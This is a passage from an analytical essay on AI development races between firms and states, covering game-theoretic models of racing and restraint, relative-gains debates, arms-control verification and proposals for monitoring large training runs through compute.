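Firms that hold back advance along the threshold at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If the hazard is constant, what happens depends on two limits:

lower limit = (1 − g)(α − β)

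upper limit = (1 − g)α

If the hazard is below the lower limit, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. If it is above the upper limit, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. Between the two limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further past the threshold, the limits apply to an "effective hazard" instead, which is the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the growing one.

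With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The lower limit compares racing together with pacing together. Profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. Racing together adds 0.5 to their growth, which is worth the risk to the firms if the hazard is below 0.5. In that case, no threat could make them pace forever, because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as if both raced.

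The upper limit concerns a firm that is slightly ahead, exactly at the threshold, and facing a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing from 1 to 0.5, the leader gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time. Each unit is worth α = 2, so its growth falls by 1. But it avoids all danger until the rival catches up. If the hazard is above 1, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if the rival never slows. The limit doesn't include β because the rival makes the same progress whether or not the leader slows.

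| Hazard | β = 1 (positional share 0.5) | β = 1.8 (positional share 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Only racing is stable** | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| **Both are stable** | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| **Only pacing is stable** | Above 1 | Above 1 |

The lower limit is the upper limit multiplied by one minus the positional share. When the share is close to 1, the firms gain almost nothing by racing together, so even a small danger makes pacing better for both. The more relative the payoff, the less danger it takes to make restraint possible. Restraint still isn't certain, because each firm gains as much as before from its own progress.

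Suppose a firm racing against a rival that stands still would multiply its profit by about seven in five years. The limits of 0.5 and 1 then correspond to yearly chances of disaster of about 10% and 18% once the leader is past the threshold. With β at 1.8, the lower limit drops to about 2% a year. Faster safety research reduces both limits, because pacing then requires firms to give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the first column fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

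### Trust between the limits

Between the limits, firms can race even though both would prefer not to. At a hazard of 0.75, with β = 1 and future profits discounted at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time, pacing forever is worth 25% more to each firm than racing forever. The firms are like hockey players who would all wear helmets if they expected the others to. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

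In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms, each of which fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. Stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the firms trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes.

Faster detection can make an agreement to stop fail. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof instead of stopping on the agreed date, and if both wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Agreeing on a date can still work if the average delay in detecting whether a rival has stopped is more than about 2.3 units of time, but it fails if the delay is somewhat shorter. Restraint becomes possible again when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then expect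 a willing rival to follow quickly. An agreement that improves monitoring only a little may therefore be worse than one that leaves monitoring unchanged.

### A leader that waits for its rival

Oddly, a leader may let its rival catch up in the September model's pacing equilibrium. Suppose the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival has 0.10. The leader advances at speed 0.5 and the rival at full speed, so they are level after 0.2 units of time, and both pace from then on.

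The leader accepts this because the rival has no reason to slow down while it is behind. In the model, only the more capable firm creates danger, so the follower can race below the threshold without risk. Once the two are level, the follower's next step would endanger its own profits too. Under an agreement that froze the leader's advantage, the follower would give up profit without making anyone safer.

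Waiting is a mistake if the rival never stops racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that waits and then has to resume racing earns about 1.5% less than one that raced from the start. The loss is small because the leader also gets a short period without danger, but it is large enough that a leader who expects the worst will race immediately.

Whether and when a leader pauses also depends on how far safety lags behind capabilities at the start. A leader slightly above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses. Its rival is racing too, so the lead doesn't grow, but the leader keeps all of it for longer before the rival starts to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would give up too much growth and remain in danger while it waited. Rivals therefore have a better chance of agreeing before their capabilities far exceed what they can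 make safe.

### Hidden capabilities

In the September model as described so far, each firm can see its rival's capability at every moment and respond immediately. But AI companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the new capability.

A firm can cheat by racing in secret during this lag while its rival paces, which gives it a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but both firms then advance at the same top speed, so the lead is permanent. Between the two limits, firms will keep pacing only if the lag is short enough.

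With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and the same discount rate of 1.5, their formula gives these results:

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives | In years, if a unit of time is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | About 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | About 3 years |
| 0.90 | 1.41 | About 7 years |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag |

The agreement is most fragile just above the lower limit, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, so the threat of a race is weak. A return to racing is a worse punishment when the firms' progress mostly cancels out, so it deters more cheating. At a hazard of 0.75, for example, raising β from 1 to 1.8 increases the longest tolerable lag from 0.63 to 0.78.

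Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company. This would shorten the lag without requiring anyone to release a model early.

### What the model leaves out

The two firms are equally fast and have the same payoffs. They also know the hazard, which nobody knows for AI. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8. With β at 1, the first firm would prefer that both race, so they have no basis for an agreement. With β at 1.8, both estimates are above the lower limit of 0.1, and the firms could probably agree to pace without agreeing on the hazard.

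The firms' decisions depend only on their own profits, so the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. At a hazard of 0.4, two firms with β = 1 would choose to race even if racing left everyone else much worse off, so any limit would have to come from outside the industry.

The model also assumes that a follower can't cause a disaster. If a careless laboratory with a less capable AI system could cause one, a leader that waited would only be giving it time to do so. The model further assumes that a leader can't lock in its advantage by shutting its rival out of the market or attacking it. This last assumption is the most important one for applying the model to states.

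### Does concern for relative standing make racing inevitable?

Others expect rivals to race regardless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma in which each cuts safety to the minimum, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while harm from AI that doesn't do what people intend lies further in the future. But the model's payoff includes no shared disaster, and neither country can respond to the other's choice. A country in the model would race even without rivalry, so concern for relative standing doesn't produce the result.

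The political scientist Joseph Grieco made an older and more careful case in 1988. He argued that states judge a deal partly by the gap it creates, and wrote a state's payoff as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it minds a gap. This is the same as (1 + k)V − kW, so α is 1 + k and β is k. With k = 1, a state refuses any deal that gives its partner more than twice as much as itself. With k = 9, it refuses if its partner gains more than about 11% extra. But it accepts any deal that benefits both equally, however large k is.

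We can put Grieco's weights into Fudenberg and Koh's limits, again with g = 0.5.

| k | α | β | Positional share | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |

If rivals care more about the gap, α and β rise by the same amount. The lower limit doesn't change, so restraint is no harder to sustain between rivals who trust each other. But the upper limit rises, so racing can persist at much higher hazards. In the earlier example, β rose from 1 to 1.8 while α stayed at 2, and only the lower limit changed. The positional share is 0.9 both there and in the last row here, so we can't judge whether an agreement would hold from the share alone. We also need to know how much a rival gains from its own progress.

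Other models support this distinction. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, firms compete for market share, and the sharper the contest, the more share a small advantage in capability brings. A sharper contest increases both each firm's reward for its own progress and the harm it suffers from its rival's. It also pushes back the furthest point at which the firms would stop.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the winner of a safe race a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60% but adds a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. If W is 1, its expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.57, so it races. If W is 0.2, its expected payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.87, so it doesn't race. A country can therefore favour a moratorium out of self-interest alone if the winner's advantage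 is small enough.

### The replies of Powell and Snidal

Grieco assumed that states care about the gap between their gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived that concern from the situation states are in. Suppose a deal gives one state 10 and another 14, and the difference would let the second state seize 20 from the first in a war. If attacking costs the second state 5, it will attack and leave the first with −10, so the first should refuse the deal even if it cares only about its own wealth. If attacking costs 30, the second state would lose more than it gained by attacking, so the first should accept its 10.

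By Powell's argument, how much countries worry about their relative standing in AI depends on what a lead would let them do. If a country could use a temporary lead to disable its rival's computers or weapons, the rival would be right to fear even an agreement that made both richer. If it couldn't, a lead of a few months would matter much less. Whether a lead could be used this way depends partly on military technology, and the answer could change as AI improves.

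Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains makes cooperation between two states harder. But he found that this concern matters much less if their situation isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and even less if there are more than two states. For example, if two of five states trade with each other, they may gain equally and both pull ahead of the other three, so concern for relative gains can be a reason to cooperate. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed the claim about the number of states, arguing that it depended on two inaccurate assumptions.

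Even if Snidal is right about trade, his point about the number of rivals doesn't help a cap that everyone has to keep. With five companies bidding for the $100 million contract, the $5 million cap requires d to be at least 0.59, compared with 0.43 for two. Each honest company wins less often, so it has more to gain by cheating. His first point applies better. A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where rivals mainly need to trust each other, and concern for rank then does less damage.

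Much of the disagreement is therefore about the rivals' circumstances. The pessimists have a strong case if racing doesn't endanger the rivals themselves, if the rivals can't see and respond to each other's moves in time, or if one of them could turn a lead into force. Their case is weaker when none of these is true, even if both sides care a lot about being ahead.

### Why firms that fear disaster still race

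Some leaders of AI companies warn about disaster while spending billions of dollars to build the technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that this can be rational, even if it looks insincere. In its model, firms competing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them.

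A firm can't escape the disaster by dropping out of the race. "Because other firms are racing," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), each firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A simple example separates two versions of this trap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the first firm to deploy AGI an expected payoff of

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

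where V is the value of the market, S is the share left for the second firm, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is the cost of disaster and I is the investment. Suppose V is 100, π is 60%, and S and I are zero. If both firms race, each has an even chance of being first. Each suffers the full cost of a disaster whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is the same whether one firm races or both do.

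| Expected payoff to one firm | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 0 | 0 |
| **Only this firm races** | 20 | −20 |
| **Only the rival races** | −40 | −80 |
| **Both race** | −10 | −50 |

With D at 100, each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms race and get −10 when they could have had 0, so an agreement not to race needs penalties. With D at 200, a race is worse for both firms, but an agreement is easier to keep. Neither firm wants to race alone, because even a certain winner can expect to lose 20. If the rival races, however, racing too improves a firm's payoff from −80 to −50, so the agreement would last without penalties as long as each firm believed that the other was keeping it.

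Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when one firm convincingly commits to go more slowly and invest more in safety, its competitors can slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This gives a firm a selfish reason to prove that it is holding back. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on a similar response when it waits for its rival. In the country model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, however, a pause can only weaken the country that pauses.

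The trap also helps explain why firms may ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want the rule and still race until it takes effect. A firm that expects the rule to keep out new competitors also has reason to ask for it. Regulators have some reason to consider such requests, since the race is safer with fewer firms in the model, but the model leaves out what customers would lose from weaker competition.

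Restricting the firms' resources is a less reliable remedy. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make disaster more or less likely depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make the race safer, because a firm that expects AGI to be worth having has a reason to spend on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could delay AGI but make disaster more likely.

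## How to choose a limit that can be checked

Any agreement is harder to keep when rivals are slow to detect cheating, and how quickly they detect it depends largely on what they agreed to limit. For AI, they have four main options: the model itself, the computing power (compute) used to train it, a particular use, or the rules of the contest.

| Target | What an observer checks | What the limit gives up | How a cheat gets around it |
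|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Tests of what the model can do | Every use of the model | Changing the software after the test |
| **Training compute** | Chips, buildings, electricity and records of large training runs | Whatever larger models would have added | Hiding chips, or finding methods that need fewer |
| **Use** | Conduct and its effects | Only that use | Acting in secret, or claiming a permitted purpose |
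| **Rules of the contest** | What rivals submit to the organiser | Usually little | Competing somewhere else |

Contest rules, such as batch auctions and page limits, are the easiest limits to check, but they need an organiser with authority over all the rivals, and two countries competing to build better AI don't have one.

### The cost of limiting a whole model

A general-purpose model has both absolute and positional uses. Suppose two countries are each considering training a more capable model. Each would use its model to design drugs, write software and win over voters in a third country where the two compete for influence. The figures are invented and in billions of dollars.

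| Use | Gain from a country's own model | Loss from the rival's model | Net gain if both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designing drugs** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Writing software** | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| **Winning over voters** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Training the model costs each country $12 billion, and the influence campaign costs another $3 billion. If both countries train the model and run the campaigns, each ends up $3 billion better off. If they agree not to train the model, each gains nothing. If they train it but agree not to run the campaigns, each gains $6 billion. A ban on the model is therefore worse for them than no agreement, even though one of the model's three main uses is purely positional.

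If the model could also cause a disaster, and the expected damage to each country were more than $6 billion, not training it would be the best of the three choices. The case for limiting a general-purpose model therefore depends mostly on dangers that a limit on its uses can't prevent, and relative advantage alone is rarely a good enough reason.

### Which weapons states have managed to limit

Governments have faced similar choices with weapons that resemble civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It is high when the two versions look different, come from different production lines, appear in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces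 and economy use the technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap.

Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so states need more inspections. High integration makes each inspection riskier, because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement. The 24 technologies produced 29 episodes because some of them changed over time.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Examples | Episodes | With an agreement |
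|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970, early spacecraft | 2 | 2 |
| **High** | High | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 | 16 |
| **Low** | Low | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, hypersonic vehicles | 6 | 3 |
| **Low** | High | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space systems since 1970, modern biotechnology | 5 | 1 |

Vaynman and Volpe expected the best prospects for agreement in the first group and modest ones in the next two. They called the last group a "dead zone" because states need intrusive inspections there but can't safely allow them. The only agreement in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for verifying compliance.

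States have agreed to limits on nuclear technology even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any risk to other military secrets. By contrast, navies and merchants both depended on ships, but guns and armour made a battleship easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections.

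Space systems had neither advantage by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have settled the question, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

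Drones followed a similar path. States limited early military drones, which looked unlike anything civilian. After about 2006, cheap commercial models spread, and inspecting a civilian drone factory could reveal how many military drones a country was able to build. Cyber weapons have been in the dead zone from the start, because the same code can test a network or attack it and nearly every organisation has networks.

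### Does the classification predict agreements?

The best evidence that it does comes from technologies that changed groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Both launched missiles and spacecraft with the same rockets from similar pads, so the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Military and civilian space systems, by contrast, became harder to tell apart, and no new limits on weapons in space followed the 1967 treaty.

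Even the rocket case has another explanation. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellite surveillance for the agreement of the 1970s. Vaynman, who co-wrote both papers, replies with Volpe that by 1962 US intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities but couldn't tell the civilian programme from the military one. That is a good argument, but the rockets and the satellites changed in the same years, and both probably helped.

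Other parts of the classification fit past outcomes better than they could have predicted them. Modern biotechnology and chemical weapons both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put only biotechnology in the dead zone. They put chemical weapons, which did get an inspection regime, in the group where they expected inspections. Someone with only the scores couldn't have predicted which of the two would get one. Vaynman and Volpe also count the absence of limits on motor vehicles as strong support, although their summary records no attempt to negotiate any.

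Distinguishability seems to matter more than integration. All 18 episodes with high distinguishability produced an agreement, although three of those agreements were imposed on defeated countries. Among the other 11 episodes, states reached agreements in 3 of 6 with low integration and 1 of 5 with high integration, a difference that could easily be chance. In a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible. The classification is therefore more useful for identifying which obstacle negotiators will face than for predicting whether they will overcome it.

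### When checking reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why more inspections may not solve the problem. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

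In their model, a state considers starting a secret weapons programme. If we ignore the small discount for time, it will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that the programme succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it hasn't succeeded yet. S is the saving from the agreement, which the cheat stands to lose. G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the cost of trying.

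Suppose S is $20 billion, G is $100 billion and k is $2 billion. Monitoring has to catch at least 33% of unfinished programmes if λ is 10%, and at least 88% if λ is 20%. Suppose also that any monitoring that catches more than half would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The states can then agree in the first case but not in the second. So a technology that lets a cheat succeed quickly is harder to limit, even if it is no harder to see.

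Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections needed for limits on armies and air forces. It feared that inspections would reveal how small its stocks of war material were and make France doubt Britain's promise of protection. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because the sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the dispute ended in war.

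Inspections can be safer for the inspected country when they measure less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked identical.

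A wider ban can also avoid the problem, but it takes away civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell an army truck from a delivery truck, but every country would have lost its delivery trucks. A ban on general-purpose models has the same drawback.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, and access to the code could expose secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability, as the cyber norms do, but then other states can respond only after the damage is done.

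Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also rejected a general ban, comparing "no AI" to a decision in the late 19th century to have no industrialisation. They thought states might limit particular military uses, and considered four ways to check:

- Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could change it after they left.
- States could limit visible features, for example by banning all small armed drones instead of only autonomous ones.
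- States could regulate behaviour, such as how an unmanned ship acts near other ships. This wouldn't work for uses that rivals can't see, such as AI that advises nuclear commanders.
- States could restrict chips, if only a few companies continued to make the best ones.

In their historical cases, complete bans on a weapon, such as blinding lasers, have mostly lasted, but rules that allowed submarines and bombers and restricted what they could target collapsed in wartime. A limit on one use of AI therefore needs a line that is easy to recognise, such as "no attacks on power grids" rather than "no destabilising cyber operations".

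Limits on the model itself are the hardest to check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept. Nobody has an equivalent for predicting what harm an AI system might do. Methods for examining a model's internal workings aren't yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

But whether AI falls in the dead zone depends on what the agreement limits. An inspector can't easily tell a military model from a civilian one, but can count chips. A cap on chips would be more like the naval treaties' caps on tonnage, which applied to something large and visible. AI's integration would still be high, so secrecy would remain a problem, but one that states have often managed when distinguishability was high.

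### Why training compute is visible, and why that isn't enough

Training the most capable models takes thousands of advanced chips working together, with large supplies of power and cooling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this makes a large training run easier to see than most AI activity, and that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare any run above a set size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could continue to develop AI without being taken by surprise.

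Inspections could expose secrets, because the same chips may also serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Regular reports on their use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. Better AI would help inspectors find prohibited runs, but it would also help them work out these secrets, perhaps from data they had stored years earlier. Daley expects a vicious circle in which the inspected country shares less because it fears spying, so the other country has more doubts and demands more access.

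Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate information about whether the inspected country complied from everything else, and let that country check what the system recorded. The missile-factory sensor did this for a single fact. Daley says it is still conjecture that anyone can do this for a large computing cluster when a government is trying to defeat the system.

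Even a good verification system leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed directly from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### What verification research has learned since 2022

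When Scharre and Lamberth wrote, restricting compute was one idea among several, and they weren't sure that developers would keep paying for larger training runs. Researchers have since produced detailed proposals and begun to measure what monitoring can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the task into three parts: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

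New chips are the easiest to track, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Hidden chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, unless someone has deliberately concealed them. In the study behind that figure, an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by a facility with 10,000 H100s, but missed the few smaller ones. Public records link 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Many of the rest can probably be traced, but about a million could still be unaccounted for.

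Known chips need monitoring too, and simple measurements aren't enough. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether electricity use can reveal undeclared work. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to about 6% when inspectors could also rerun the declared work under strict conditions, but governments fear giving inspectors that access.

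*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would help with filterability, but it can't record data from a cluster that inspectors don't know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that international proposals depend on other tools that don't yet exist in a form suitable for governance, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

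Governments have a much better idea of what they could verify than they did in 2022. An agreement covering only the largest training runs is much closer to being checkable than one covering all advanced AI.

### Why a compute limit needs revising

Governments want to limit dangerous capability, and compute is only a temporary substitute for it, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model requires 100,000 chips today and the number falls by two-thirds each year. It would need about 11,000 chips after two years and about 3,700 after three, a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably. Daley adds that some models get better results by using more compute on each answer after training, so a limit on training compute misses part of the improvement.

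Negotiators could lower the threshold every year, but then they would have to monitor many more facilities, including harmless ones. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared already set thresholds for banning training that vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.

Governments could also restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check such a rule. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, which should make violations easier to notice. Violations would be harder to notice if AI systems took over most of the research. A research ban would block useful discoveries, so it has much the same drawback as a ban on the model.

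More chips can weaken an agreement even if nobody cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but continue to add computing power. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need less than 6, so the leader would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, which uses assumed figures, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. It can hold for about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but can't hold at all if monitoring costs twice as much. This suggests that a pause in training would last longer if it also capped the number of chips.

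The response to a violation also has to be quick, because inspectors can't undo a prohibited training run once the developer has finished and copied the model. Daley therefore recommends monitoring during training and agreeing in advance on penalties, such as extra inspections or loss of access to the other country's market.

### Choosing a target

The best limit is usually the narrowest one that rivals can check. A narrow limit preserves more of AI's absolute benefits and lets inspectors see less. Rivals should accept a wider limit only if the danger is serious and a narrower one would leave them too little time to respond.

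| Situation | What to limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders would lose more than the restraint would save** | Nothing | Ordinary drug discovery |
| **One organiser controls the contest, and rivals can't easily compete elsewhere** | The venue's rules | Trading speed, if one regulator covers all the exchanges |
| **No organiser, but violations are easy to recognise and victims can recover and respond** | The use | Theft of trade secrets |
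| **Waiting for harm is too dangerous, and the activity needs a scarce, visible input** | The input, with regular revision | Very large training runs |
| **The activity is dangerous, but rivals can't check a limit without exposing vital secrets** | Nothing that depends on verification; strengthen defences instead | Tools for finding software flaws |

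## Frontier AI models: terms between unequal rivals

Inspectors might be able to check compliance with a cap on very large training runs, but the rivals would first have to agree on how high each one's cap should be. The bidding companies in the earlier examples were identical, so equal limits suited both. The leading AI companies aren't equal, and neither are the United States and China. The side that is ahead may see a limit as surrendering its lead, even if the side that is behind thinks it's fair.

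### How much of a lead's value is relative

Companies and countries compete for different things, so the equal-increase test has to be applied to each separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers. If all their models improve equally, their market shares stay about the same, so better models give them mostly a relative advantage. But their customers benefit from the better models, so an agreement to hold back improvements would probably be a cartel unless the race also endangers the public.

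Much of a frontier model's value to a country is absolute. A better model can help China design drugs regardless of which models the United States has. In military uses, the positional share is close to 1, and it is above 1 if both sides mainly get better at destroying things. A lead matters most in military uses, where its value depends on how long it lasts.

### Does a lead last?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI leads are short because knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model worked, but releasing the model in September 2024 showed rivals that the approach succeeded. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, a method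 called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads rest on factories and manufacturing know-how, which are harder to copy than software. They conclude that no country could win the AI race permanently unless it used a temporary lead to cripple its rival, which would be war.

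Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled when a temporary lead would become lasting. One bloc of countries gets a head start of 3 to 24 months over another. Its lead in technology then changes each year by

λ × current lead

plus some feedback from wider use of AI. Copying makes λ negative, and AI that speeds up research on the next AI makes it positive. At the lowest value Sytsma considered, −0.3, the lead halves about every 2.3 years. At the highest, 0.5, it doubles about every 1.4 years.

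Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the blocs were on course to draw level in 20–24% of simulations, and the leader became at least 100 times richer than the other bloc within 20 years in 39–62%. In the rest, the gap was set to widen, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the blocs drew level.

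These figures are shares of simulations, not forecasts. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed that a lead compounds. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The result depends mostly on whether AI-run AI research produces gains that the leader can keep. The highest λ, 0.5, assumes that a quarter of the extra speed is unavailable to the follower. If only 5% were, the same calculation would put λ at about 0.1, and the lead would take almost seven years to double.

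In May 2026, Arbel and Tokson doubted that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This makes a lasting lead more plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the gain will leak to rivals.

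Sytsma's model tracks only the ratio between the two blocs' incomes, so even if the gap lasts, the follower could end up richer than it is today, though far poorer than the leader. The follower has most to fear if the leader could turn its wealth into force.

### Why each side wants different terms

Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and the follower has 60, and another year of racing would add 40 to each. Each side gains 1 from every point of its own capability and loses 0.9 from every point of its rival's. Going past 100 also creates a shared danger, with an expected loss of 20 for each side.

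| Terms | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 140 | 100 | 30 | −46 |
| **Freeze** | 100 | 60 | 46 | −30 |
| **Leader stops, follower may reach 70** | 100 | 70 | 37 | −20 |
| **Equal cap** | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Both sides prefer a freeze to a race. But the follower would much rather have an equal cap, which erases the lead, and the leader would rather race than accept one. If the leader stops at 100, it will agree to let the follower reach at most 77, and the follower will accept any limit above 44. Both would therefore accept a limit between 44 and 77, but they would disagree about where in that range to set it. Without the shared danger, the leader would allow at most 55 and the follower would insist on at least 64, so no limit would satisfy both.

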